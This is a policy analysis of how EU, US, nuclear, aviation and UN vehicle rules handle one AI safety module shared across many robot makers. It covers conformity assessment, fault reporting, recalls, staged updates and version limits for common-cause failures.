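Suppose a supplier sells the same AI person-detection module to ten robot makers. Each maker builds a different robot around it and sells a thousand across Europe. The module stops the robot when it detects a person, but it often misses people who are kneeling.

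### When software counts as a safety component

The Regulation treats a safety component as a product in its own right. Its manufacturer has to assess it, document it and give it a CE marking, the sign that a manufacturer declares a product to meet EU requirements. Software is a safety component if it meets four conditions:

- The supplier sells it independently, not only as part of a finished machine.
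- The supplier designed or intended it to perform a safety function.
- Its failure would endanger people.
- The machine can work without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

The module meets all four conditions. A robot without it would still carry pallets but would not stop for people. The supplier therefore has the same legal duties as a company that makes safety laser scanners, and cannot leave them all to the robot makers.

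### Who assesses the module

Most machinery manufacturers assess their own products. The Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. For products in Part A, the manufacturer always needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. For products in Part B, the manufacturer needs one unless it follows harmonised standards, or European Commission specifications, that cover all the relevant requirements for that kind of product.

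Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". If the term means that a model keeps learning in service, a supplier can stay out of Part A by freezing the model before sale, but if it means any behaviour that comes from training, a component with a frozen model is in Part A too.

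| If the module counts as | Who has to assess it |
|---|---|
| Self-evolving machine learning (Part A) | A notified body, always |
| A protective device that detects people (Part B) | A notified body, unless suitable standards or specifications exist and the supplier follows them |
| Other safety software (in neither part) | The supplier |

A supplier who sells the software together with a camera and a computer would find it hard to avoid Part B, but one who sells only frozen software could argue that the last row applies.

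For now, Part B also leads to a notified body. On 6 August 2026, EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, noted in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation were not yet available. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until then, and also to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. For the module, those standards would presumably include ISO 13849-1.

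In a type examination, the notified body studies the technical documents and at least one representative specimen, then issues a certificate valid for up to five years. A single specimen can represent every copy because the copies are identical, and the examination is the same no matter how many modules the supplier sells.

Each of the ten makers can normally assess its own robot, because containing a certified module does not by itself mean that a robot needs a notified body. The makers might instead build the bare model into their own control systems, so that nobody sells it independently as a safety component. A notified body must then assess that part of each robot if the model counts as self-evolving. Up to ten notified bodies would examine the same model, and one of them might well test it with a kneeling person. They must tell one another when they refuse or withdraw a certificate,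 but when they issue one, they have to share this only if asked.

### What the supplier and the makers must document

The supplier's technical file contains the risk assessment, the design and the test results. For a product whose safety depends on sensor data, it also describes, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, the data, and the development, testing and validation methods. The file resembles the safety manual that IEC requires for reusable software, except that the supplier writes it for the authorities rather than the buyer.

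An authority can also demand the source code or programming logic of safety software if it needs them to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as human-readable, and the millions of numbers in a trained model are not. An inspector looking for the gap would learn more from the description of the training data.

Each robot maker writes a separate file for its robot and includes, where appropriate, the EU declaration of conformity for the module. All ten files could therefore identify the same module. But each maker keeps its own file for at least ten years and hands it over when an authority gives a reason for asking. The Regulation does not set up a central register where someone could search for the module by name.

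The robots carry some of this information too. A machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. If its behaviour is self-evolving and it works with some autonomy, its safety software must also record data on its safety decisions, and this data must remain available for one year. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), two trade union officials, imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, and whose driver has no record showing why. From January 2027 such a record might exist, but the driver would have no right to it because the Regulation reserves it for proving conformity to an authority. Data from an accident in March could also be deleted before the same fault causes another accident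 in a different country in the summer of the next year.

### When an update is a substantial modification

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine in the course of business legally becomes its manufacturer and must assess it again. A change, including a digital one, counts only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. That hazard or risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

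Suppose the supplier sends out an update that detects kneeling workers but misses people in reflective vests. If the robot makers planned for regular updates, this is not a substantial modification, even though the robots have become more dangerous for some workers. If the makers did not plan for updates, the change still does not count as a substantial modification as long as another update can solve the problem. It probably would count if each robot needed an additional laser scanner and a new stop circuit. A supplier who had sent the update without the makers' knowledge could then, in principle, become the legal manufacturer of 10,000 robots. The definition works much better for a factory that fits a longer arm to its robot than for a retrained model.

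The module's certificate is a stronger control. A supplier with a type-examination certificate must report every change to the approved type that may affect conformity to the notified body and get its approval. Retraining a person detector is surely such a change, so a supplier who releases a new version each month would need an approval each month. The wording concerns the approved type and does not directly address copies already running in robots, but the supplier would probably send the same version to old and new robots and need the approval anyway.

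### Who has to report and correct the fault

If a robot hits a kneeling worker in a Polish warehouse, the Regulation does not require the warehouse company, as a user, to report the accident to the robot's maker. National workplace law may require a report to the labour inspectorate.

A maker that has reason to believe its robot does not meet the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the robot endangers people, the maker must also inform the authorities in every member state where it has sold the robot. These duties depend on a failure to meet the requirements, and one accident may not be enough to show such a failure. Every person detector eventually misses someone, and the maker may attribute the accident to poor lighting.

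The maker has no explicit duty to tell the module's supplier or the other nine makers. It will usually complain to the supplier anyway, because it wants a working module. The supplier then has the same duties for the module as the maker has for the robot, and must correct every affected module it has sold in the EU. But it has to inform only the authorities in countries where it sold modules. If all ten makers have their factories in Germany and Italy, the supplier might notify only those two countries, even though the robots are used in twenty.

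The other nine makers now have reason to doubt their own robots. If each of the ten sells in eight countries, one fault produces 80 notifications, each about one brand of robot.

An authority that investigates a dangerous robot must inform the Commission and the other member states if it finds that the problem extends beyond national borders. It can also act against a robot that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, such as one whose AI model has a known error rate that turns out to be too high. In that case, the authority must report the robot's supply chain to the Commission. Of all the information authorities must exchange, this is the most likely to reveal that two brands of robot contain the same module.

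### A general robot model

If the supplier sells the ten makers a general model that moves their robots, and each maker adds a conventional safety layer, the model is not a safety component. It fails two of the four conditions, because it does not perform a safety function and the robots cannot work without it. It is also not "partly completed machinery", which has to be an assembly of parts.

The Machinery Regulation therefore does not treat the model as a product. The model's supplier needs no notified body, technical file or CE marking, and has no duty under the Regulation to correct a fault or notify an authority. In this sense the model is outside the component rules, even though all 10,000 robots depend on it.

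The Regulation still covers the robots, so each maker must ensure that errors in the control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations and that a self-evolving robot does not act outside its defined task and space. Making one company responsible for the finished machine is reasonable, because only that company knows what the robot's arm can hold and how strong its motors are. The arrangement is weaker for harm that a safety layer cannot detect, such as when a hospital robot hands over the wrong medicine. Ten makers would each have to discover that problem and persuade a supplier without duties under the Regulation to correct it.

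A model that both moves the robot and protects people is harder to classify. A humanoid's learned balance controller arguably does both, because the robot cannot stop safely without it. The robot maker would then need a notified body if the controller counts as self-evolving. But the robot also needs the controller to walk, so the controller may still fail the last condition for a safety component. The supplier could then remain outside the Regulation even though people's safety depends directly on its model.

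### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. AI in machinery is high-risk if it is either a safety component or itself a product under the Machinery Regulation, and if the law also requires an outside assessment. Under the original plan, both laws would have applied in full to the module.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this division on 27 July 2026. Only a few of the AI Act's provisions now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, mainly the rule for classifying AI as high-risk. The Commission must write the corresponding safety requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, legal texts it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the member states. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two.

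| Date | Rules for AI safety components in new machinery |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The 2006 Machinery Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| By 2 August 2028 | The Machinery Regulation with added requirements from the AI Act |

The Machinery Regulation's own requirements, including those on self-evolving machines, will apply throughout the wait until 2028. The gap is therefore smaller than Ståhl and Romani suggest when they object that workers' safeguards are in limbo until then. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in other products to the same date in August 2028. European Parliament Research, in *AI Act* (2025, updated on 21 October 2026), likewise expects the Act to take full effect in 2028. But the requirements that would help most with a shared fault, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, are still delayed.

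The effect of the monitoring and reporting duties will depend on whom the Commission makes responsible. If the supplier has to monitor the module in all ten brands, it will see every reported accident, but if each robot maker monitors only its own robots, the reports will stay separate. The Commission also has to put these duties into an annex on how to design and build machines, where a duty to report accidents fits poorly.

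The AI Act requires a company with a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers of models and components on the information and technical access it needs. Under the Omnibus, that rule no longer applies directly to machinery, and it is not among those the delegated acts must reflect. The Commission might still include a similar rule. If it does not, a robot maker will have to negotiate for that information, and a small maker may not get much from a large AI company.

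Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those listed under the AI Act to gain the presumption of conformity. The AI Act standards are also late, and EU lawmakers cited the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani add that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

The AI Act defines a safety component more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. Its definition includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a general model that controls a heavy robot arm might qualify. But the model would be high-risk only if the law also required an outside assessment, which an ordinary robot with a conventional safety layer does not need.

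The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission supervises through its AI Office. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to that office. This rule could cover a frontier model that also runs robots, and the AI Office would then be the only authority that examines the model regardless of which machine it runs. National authorities still supervise the robots, because the European Union excludes AI systems in machinery from the office's exclusive powers over systems built on such models.

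### Workplace law in the United States

No US federal authority approves industrial robots before sale, and the national robot standard, which adopts ISO 10218, is voluntary. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. If a robot puts a kneeling worker in hospital, the employer must report the injury within 24 hours to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), or to the state's own agency where there is one. An inspector can fine the warehouse company and require it to remove the hazard, for instance by fencing off the robot. But OSHA cannot order the robot maker or the module's supplier to carry out a recall, as NHTSA can with a car. Ten injuries at ten companies would normally lead to ten separate cases against employers, none of whom can repair the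 model. A lawsuit against a robot maker could reveal the supplier's name, though probably years later.

### Whether an authority would see the common cause

Suppose the fault injures 20 people a year in Europe, spread evenly over the ten makers and ten countries. Each maker hears of two injuries a year, and so does each national authority if every injury is reported. The chance that a given authority sees two or more injuries from the same brand in a year is about one in six. To most authorities, the accidents look like unrelated problems with different robots. The supplier would have 20 reports of the same failure only if every maker passed on its reports.

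If an authority suspected the module, it could confirm the connection quickly. Companies in the supply chain must keep records for ten years of who sold them products and who bought products from them. The authority could identify all ten makers with two requests, first asking one maker who supplied the module, then asking the supplier which other makers bought it. The list would not include the warehouses, because the duty covers sales between manufacturers, importers and distributors, not sales to users.

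EU countries must also send the Commission accident data every five years to help it decide which kinds of machinery need outside assessment. One criterion is the number of people who could be harmed, and machine-learning safety components have their own category. However, the data describe product categories, and the next set is due in July 2030. The data might eventually show that AI person detectors cause too many accidents, but an authority should have noticed long before then that one supplier's module was behind them.

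The supply records cover only products under the Regulation, so an authority could not use them for the general robot model. The authority would have to ask each maker which model its robots run, and no authority is responsible for comparing the answers.

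## Proposed revisions and the precedents from nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear power plants and airliners rely on redundant computers that may run the same software, and regulators in both industries have rules for faults that all the copies share. The nuclear rules cover the redundant channels within a single plant. Aviation authorities can also order a fix for every aircraft of a given type.

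### Nuclear power: assume that the software fails

A reactor's protection system monitors conditions such as pressure and temperature, and shuts the reactor down if they go outside safe limits. It has several redundant divisions. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), guides the agency's staff in reviewing digital systems of this kind. It lists identical copies of software among the reasons redundant divisions might all fail together.

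The NRC considers traditional design analysis unable to predict how likely such a failure is, so the applicant assumes that it happens and works out what the plant would do. For instance, the applicant supposes that one software defect disables every division just as a coolant pipe breaks, and has to show that something else would keep the consequences within limits. The analysis may start from realistic conditions instead of the worst possible ones, because the NRC treats these failures as less likely than those a plant must ordinarily withstand.

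The NRC's policy, which its commissioners revised in 2023, has four points:

- The applicant assesses the whole plant's defences against shared digital faults, in as much depth as the risk justifies.
- The applicant analyses each assumed failure with realistic assumptions, with methods that take account of its risk, or with both.
- The applicant shows that each failure is reasonably prevented or mitigated, or adds little to the risk. Otherwise the plant needs a diverse means of protection, one unlikely to suffer the same failure.
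- The main control room has independent displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, unless the applicant proposes an equally safe alternative.

An applicant can rule out a shared failure by building diversity into the system, but each part must be able to perform the safety function alone, and the parts may not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. If two person-detection models were trained with the same software, an NRC reviewer would probably ask whether that software is such a tool.

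The applicant can also rule out a shared failure by testing every possible combination and sequence of inputs. This is feasible for a simple device with a few switches. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), then the NRC's executive director for operations, told the commissioners that there was too little experience to be confident in any calculated probability of shared digital failures. For the most important systems, the staff would therefore not accept an argument that good design had made such a failure rarer by a stated amount. They would accept a bounding calculation, which uses a probability deliberately set too high.

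Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year. The applicant assumes that the software fails in one shutdown in 100, and that a simple, diverse backup fails in one in 1,000. The reactor then fails to shut down with a frequency of

1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per year.

If the software's true chance of failure is lower than assumed, the system is safer than calculated. Engineers can test the simple backup much more easily than estimate the chance of an unknown software fault.

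The NRC is similarly cautious about scoring diversity. It says reviewers should not accept one published method for scoring a system's diversity as the only justification, because nobody has benchmarked the method. Under ISO 13849-1, by contrast, a designer who scores 65 points may use the chart with its beta factor of 2%.

Designers who follow IEC 62340, a nuclear standard published by IEC (2007), should likewise assume that a design fault may be present in all redundant parts. The most important functions need independent systems, which can be made different through functional diversity. For example, one system might shut the reactor down when the pressure is too high and the other when the temperature is too high. Two programs written to the same specification would share its mistakes, but each of these functions has its own specification, so this approach protects against mistakes in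 the specification as well as in the program.

IEC's definition of coincidental failure includes failures that follow one another too quickly for anyone to make repairs. IEC applies it to systems in one plant, but it extends easily to fleets of robots. If a supplier needs 30 days to correct a model, two accidents two weeks apart in Poland and Spain count as one common-cause failure. IEC also lists calendar dates among the possible triggers, which would cover a security certificate that expires on every robot at midnight.

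### What the nuclear method costs

A nuclear operator may have to design, test and maintain a second protection system that might never be needed. False activations of this system can also cause harm, so the NRC expects applicants to analyse them as well as failures to act.

Dorman reports that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's US trade association, wanted applicants to be able to use risk arguments for the control-room requirement too. The staff considered this impractical, because operators without independent controls could not take over if a shared fault disabled the digital system. The commissioners nevertheless added the option of an equally safe alternative.

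Branch Technical Position 7-19 is guidance, and applicants may depart from it if they justify the difference. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a rule proposed in December 2025, would create a binding requirement that the design and development of a safety system address common-cause failures that could defeat its function. Applicants could still choose the method.

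A broader proposal from July 2026 would make other departures easier. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, applicants could justify deviations from the general design criteria within the licence application, without a separate exemption. One of those criteria calls for diversity in protection systems as far as practical. The NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

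A robot maker could adopt the central step for very little money. An engineer assessing the robot with two cameras and one person-detection model would assume that both channels miss the kneeling worker. If a laser scanner or a force limit would still prevent an injury, the engineer records why the model's fault cannot disable it. If nothing would prevent an injury, the robot needs another safeguard, however many points it scored. The analysis also stays valid through most updates, since it assumes that the model fails.

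Manual controls transfer less well to machinery. A reactor operator may have time to notice a failure and press a button, but a worker one metre from a moving arm does not. The nuclear method also covers one plant at a time, so it addresses redundant channels but doesn't account for how many other plants use the same software.

### Aviation: common-mode analysis

Aircraft designers check for shared faults with a common-mode analysis, which is described in ARP4761A, the guideline on aircraft safety assessment from the engineering society SAE International. Engineers first draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. Wherever they have treated two failures as independent, they look for anything that could cause both, such as shared software, a shared power supply or the same maintenance mistake.

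Suppose a fault tree shows that an aircraft loses elevator control only if two computers fail, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the maximum of 10⁻⁹ that authorities expect for catastrophic failures. If both computers run the same program, engineers cannot rely on that multiplication for software faults. They can give one computer different software, or develop the common program to the strictest level and justify relying on it.

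This analysis would also be useful for the robot with two cameras. It requires engineering time but no extra parts, and it would reveal a shared model that the ISO points list does not account for. Like the nuclear assessment, it covers only one machine.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying as JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft lost a little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer, which helps to control pitch and roll. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a software update made the computer susceptible to the problem.

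The trigger was apparently radiation. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* reports Airbus's finding that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. Particles upset chips in individual computers at random, but every computer with the same hardware and software had the same weakness to such upsets, and a solar storm can raise the radiation for many aircraft in the same few hours. An analysis of one aircraft that counted radiation upsets as independent would leave out this shared risk.

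The A320 has a second type of flight-control computer, with a different design and different software, that can also move the elevators. The second type helps if the first stops working, but if the computer in control sends a wrong command, it can move the aircraft before another takes over. The NRC wants applicants to consider this kind of failure, false activation, separately.

EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which is binding on aircraft operators, on 28 November, 29 days after the flight. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the next flight after 29 November, although they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive in July 2026. It kept the ban on the faulty version, L104, and allowed airlines to install suitable computers besides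 the one first specified.

On newer aircraft, the fix was essentially to undo the recent update, which took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Some older aircraft needed different hardware because the faulty version came in two forms, and technicians could load new software into only one of them.

In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US version of the order, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates three hours of labour, or $255, per aircraft. The order applied to 2,007 US aircraft, but only about 550 might need the work, for a total of $140,250. That total excludes replacement parts, for which the FAA had no price, and disruption to flights.

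The other 1,450 or so US aircraft did not have an affected configuration and could keep flying. According to AeroMorning, neither earlier software on the same computer nor a newer model of the computer had the weakness. This variety was not intended to protect against shared faults, but it reduced the number of aircraft that needed work at once.

### What robots could take from airworthiness directives

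An equivalent order for robots might forbid anyone to run version 7 of a person-detection module near people after a certain date. European machines will soon have to identify their safety software, so a robot could check its version against a published list. The owner would not need to know which company supplied the module.

Remote updates would keep the cost down. If technicians instead spent three hours on each of 10,000 robots at the FAA's hourly rate, the labour would cost $2.55 million. But a remote order could stop every hospital robot with the module at once. An authority would have to allow for that, for example by letting the robots continue at a speed low enough to be safe without the module.

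Returning to an earlier version is also harder with AI. Airbus had a previous version without the new weakness. A supplier that retrains its model every month can keep last month's version ready, but going back may restore an error that the update had corrected. If no version has ever recognised kneeling workers, going back does not help.

In its directive, EASA also invites reports about the same or similar components on aircraft that the directive does not cover, if the same unsafe condition could develop there. Ten robot makers using the same module would need a very similar arrangement.

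### Proposals before the UN vehicle group

The UN working party on automated vehicles has planned a second phase of work on Regulation 185 and its sister regulation, GTR 26, by a new group that decides by consensus. The group will hold its first official meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and must deliver draft amendments by the working party's January 2029 session (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If it delivers them only at that deadline, they would probably not take effect until 2030 because a vote and an objection period must follow.

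Five papers from October 2026 bear on shared software:

| Subject | Proposer | Status | Failures it could address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a driving system separately from the car | United Kingdom | Initial considerations | The same error in several brands at different times |
| End-to-end AI | Japan | A plan for discussion | Checks inside one car; the same error at different times |
| AI management system | Netherlands | A presentation | The same error at different times; bad updates |
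| Remote support | United Kingdom | Definitions first, possible requirements later | Many cars losing support at once |
| Safety management and reports from service | European Commission | Candidate amendments | The same error at different times; many cars failing at once |

The Commission's paper is the closest to draft legal text. The others set out subjects or approaches for the group to discuss.

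The British idea would make a driving system a "separate technical unit", a part that an authority approves in its own right, as it already does with tyres and some lighting. The supplier would be responsible for the system, and the carmaker for fitting it correctly. If five carmakers bought the system, all five could refer to one approval, but they would also all depend on one assessment. An authority that found a fault would know whose product to examine. British officials note that it is hard to divide the requirements between supplier and carmaker, that the supplier may withhold information, and that legal responsibility may be unclear.

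A discussion of the UN cybersecurity regulation shows how the companies might share information. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155*, separately approved units require data-sharing agreements, and the unit's maker must tell the carmaker when it will stop supporting the unit. The same source concludes that adding a unit does not require a new cybersecurity risk assessment of the whole vehicle. Skipping that assessment would be a poor model for driving software, because the distance at which the software has to detect a person depends on the car's brakes. The British paper does suggest testing the system in vehicles.

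Japan wants the group to consider end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Such a system can be more flexible and needs less detailed maps, but engineers may find it hard to explain a decision, reproduce it or trace the cause of an accident. Investigators need the cause to judge whether other cars in a fleet will make the same mistake. When perception and planning software are separate, engineers can at least check whether a car that drove into roadworks had detected them. Special rules for end-to-end systems could conflict with the group's mandate, which calls for performance-based, technology-neutral requirements. Japan has so far proposed three steps, from identifying the issues to considering amendments, but has not proposed any wording.

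The Dutch presentation proposes that authorities examine how a company manages AI throughout the AI's life. An AI management system would cover training data, development, testing, control of changes and monitoring in service. It would build on existing standards, without special tests for each AI product or a new approval for each model update. The company could correct a dangerous error without waiting for an authority. But a well-run company can still release a faulty model, and that version might reach every car before anyone outside the company examined it.

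The second British paper, on remote support, distinguishes switching a system off, watching over a fleet, giving a car information and driving it remotely. The UK suggests agreeing on definitions first, without new requirements. A later step could set rules for how a car must behave when expected support does not arrive. Such a rule would address Waymo's problem with overloaded staff in San Francisco, but if it required only a safe stop, cars could still block a road, as they did in Wuhan.

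The European Commission's candidate amendments cover safety management and the monitoring of vehicles in service. They include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, which is the most direct response to a mass stop in any of these papers. The plan would help only if it provided for as many cars as could stop together. In the earlier example of 100 stopped cars and ten recovery crews, clearing every car within an hour would take 50 crews. The company would have to find the other 40 elsewhere, perhaps from towing firms that other robotaxi companies are calling at the same time.

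In another paper, the Commission looks for warning signs of crashes. Researchers tested several measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Such measures could reveal a shared fault early, but a fleet average may hide it. If seven cars out of 4,000 drive into roadworks on one day, the average distance between vehicles barely changes, so the company would have to calculate the measure separately for roadworks.

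In the United States, NHTSA is considering new chapters for its voluntary guidance, including ones on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and fleet operations.

### Staged updates

The UN group's work list includes system updates but not staged release, limits on how many vehicles may run one version, or mandatory software diversity. The UN papers contain no draft wording for these possible measures.

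In a staged update, a company sends the new version to a few machines and watches them before updating the rest. This can limit the damage from a bad update or a new error that would otherwise appear across the fleet. It does not protect against a power cut or the failure of a shared remote service.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault during a trial, a company needs about three times the average number of robot-days between the fault's appearances.

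| The fault appears once in | Trial with 100 robots | Trial with 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 100 robot-days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 robot-days | 300 days | 30 days |
| 100,000 robot-days | 8 years | 300 days |

A staged rollout is therefore likely to reveal an update that stops robots as soon as they start, but unlikely to reveal one that fails to detect a person in a rare posture. To reveal the second fault, the trial must also include places where people kneel, as must a record from years of use.

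The main objection is that staging delays safety fixes. Suppose an update corrects an error that injures someone once in 100,000 robot-days. Keeping it from 9,900 robots during a ten-day trial allows

9,900 × 10 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 1 additional injury.

The trial is worthwhile, on average, only if it prevents more injuries than the delay causes. If the delay causes about one injury, and one update in 100 has a serious new fault that the trial would reveal, that fault would have to injure about 100 people across the fleet for the two risks to balance. Delaying a minor improvement causes no such harm, so the company can wait.

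A company can reduce the conflict by restricting all its machines immediately and releasing the permanent remedy in stages. Waymo began keeping its cars away from likely floods the same day one of them drove into water, long before a final remedy was ready. A robot company could similarly slow all its robots while it tests the corrected model on 100 of them.

### Version limits and required diversity

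An authority could also forbid any one version from running on more than, say, a quarter of the machines in a city. Suppose each version has a 1% chance per year of a fault that stops every robot running it. The expected number of stopped robots is 100 a year whether 10,000 robots all run one version or are split evenly among four. The split raises the yearly chance of at least one large stoppage from 1% to 3.9%, but each stoppage is likely to involve only a quarter of the robots.

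This is a good trade for a city that can cope with 2,500 stopped robots but not 10,000. It addresses simultaneous failures but does not reduce the total number of errors, and could increase it if three quarters of the robots had to run software less safe than the best available.

The four versions may share the fault that the limit was meant to contain if they all descend from one base model, even if they come from different suppliers. To enforce the limit across brands, an authority would need to know which model each robot runs.

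Every additional version needs its own assurance. A supplier that releases one update a month has 12 releases to test each year. If it maintains four parallel versions and updates each one monthly, it has 48. Each version's operating record also grows only a quarter as fast.

Like the nuclear rules, requiring diversity inside each robot would address a fault common to both channels but multiply the work. If two suppliers each provide a person detector and support its three latest versions, a robot maker could encounter nine combinations, and an update that slows one detector might disrupt its comparison with the other. A laser scanner with a simple stop circuit is usually a cheaper form of diversity because its software seldom changes.

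### Safety cases and incident reports for a fleet

A fleet-level safety case would contain claims about all the machines together. A robotaxi company might have to show that losing its support centre would not strand more than 50 cars in traffic, and that ambulances could pass within ten minutes. It could support these claims by disconnecting a group of cars on a closed site and timing the recovery crews. The Commission's recovery plan would belong in this safety case.

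This measure addresses simultaneous failures, and it suits a company that owns all its cars. It is much harder to apply to ten robot makers that use the same module. The supplier knows how the module can fail but not where the robots work, and each maker knows only its own customers. An authority would have to give one of these companies the right to collect the missing information.

Sharing incident reports among manufacturers would help with errors that appear at different times and places. The UN working party's priorities for 2027 include provisions for exchanging information about driving scenarios. If one company's incident at roadworks became a test for the others, they could check for the same error before their own cars made it. This work is only planned, and there is no published requirement that companies share every incident.

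Pooling reports can reveal a pattern much sooner. In the earlier example, one module causes 20 injuries a year, spread evenly over ten makers. If an investigator needs three similar reports to recognise a pattern, a single maker will take about 18 months to receive them. A common database would receive them in about eight weeks if each report names the module and its version.

Companies are likely to object that such reports expose them to lawsuits and reveal their suppliers. Comparing only the number of reports can also be misleading. A module with 18 reports across 9,000 robots has more reports than one with four across 1,000, but half the rate. The database would therefore also need the number of robots running each module and their working hours, which only the makers and their customers have.
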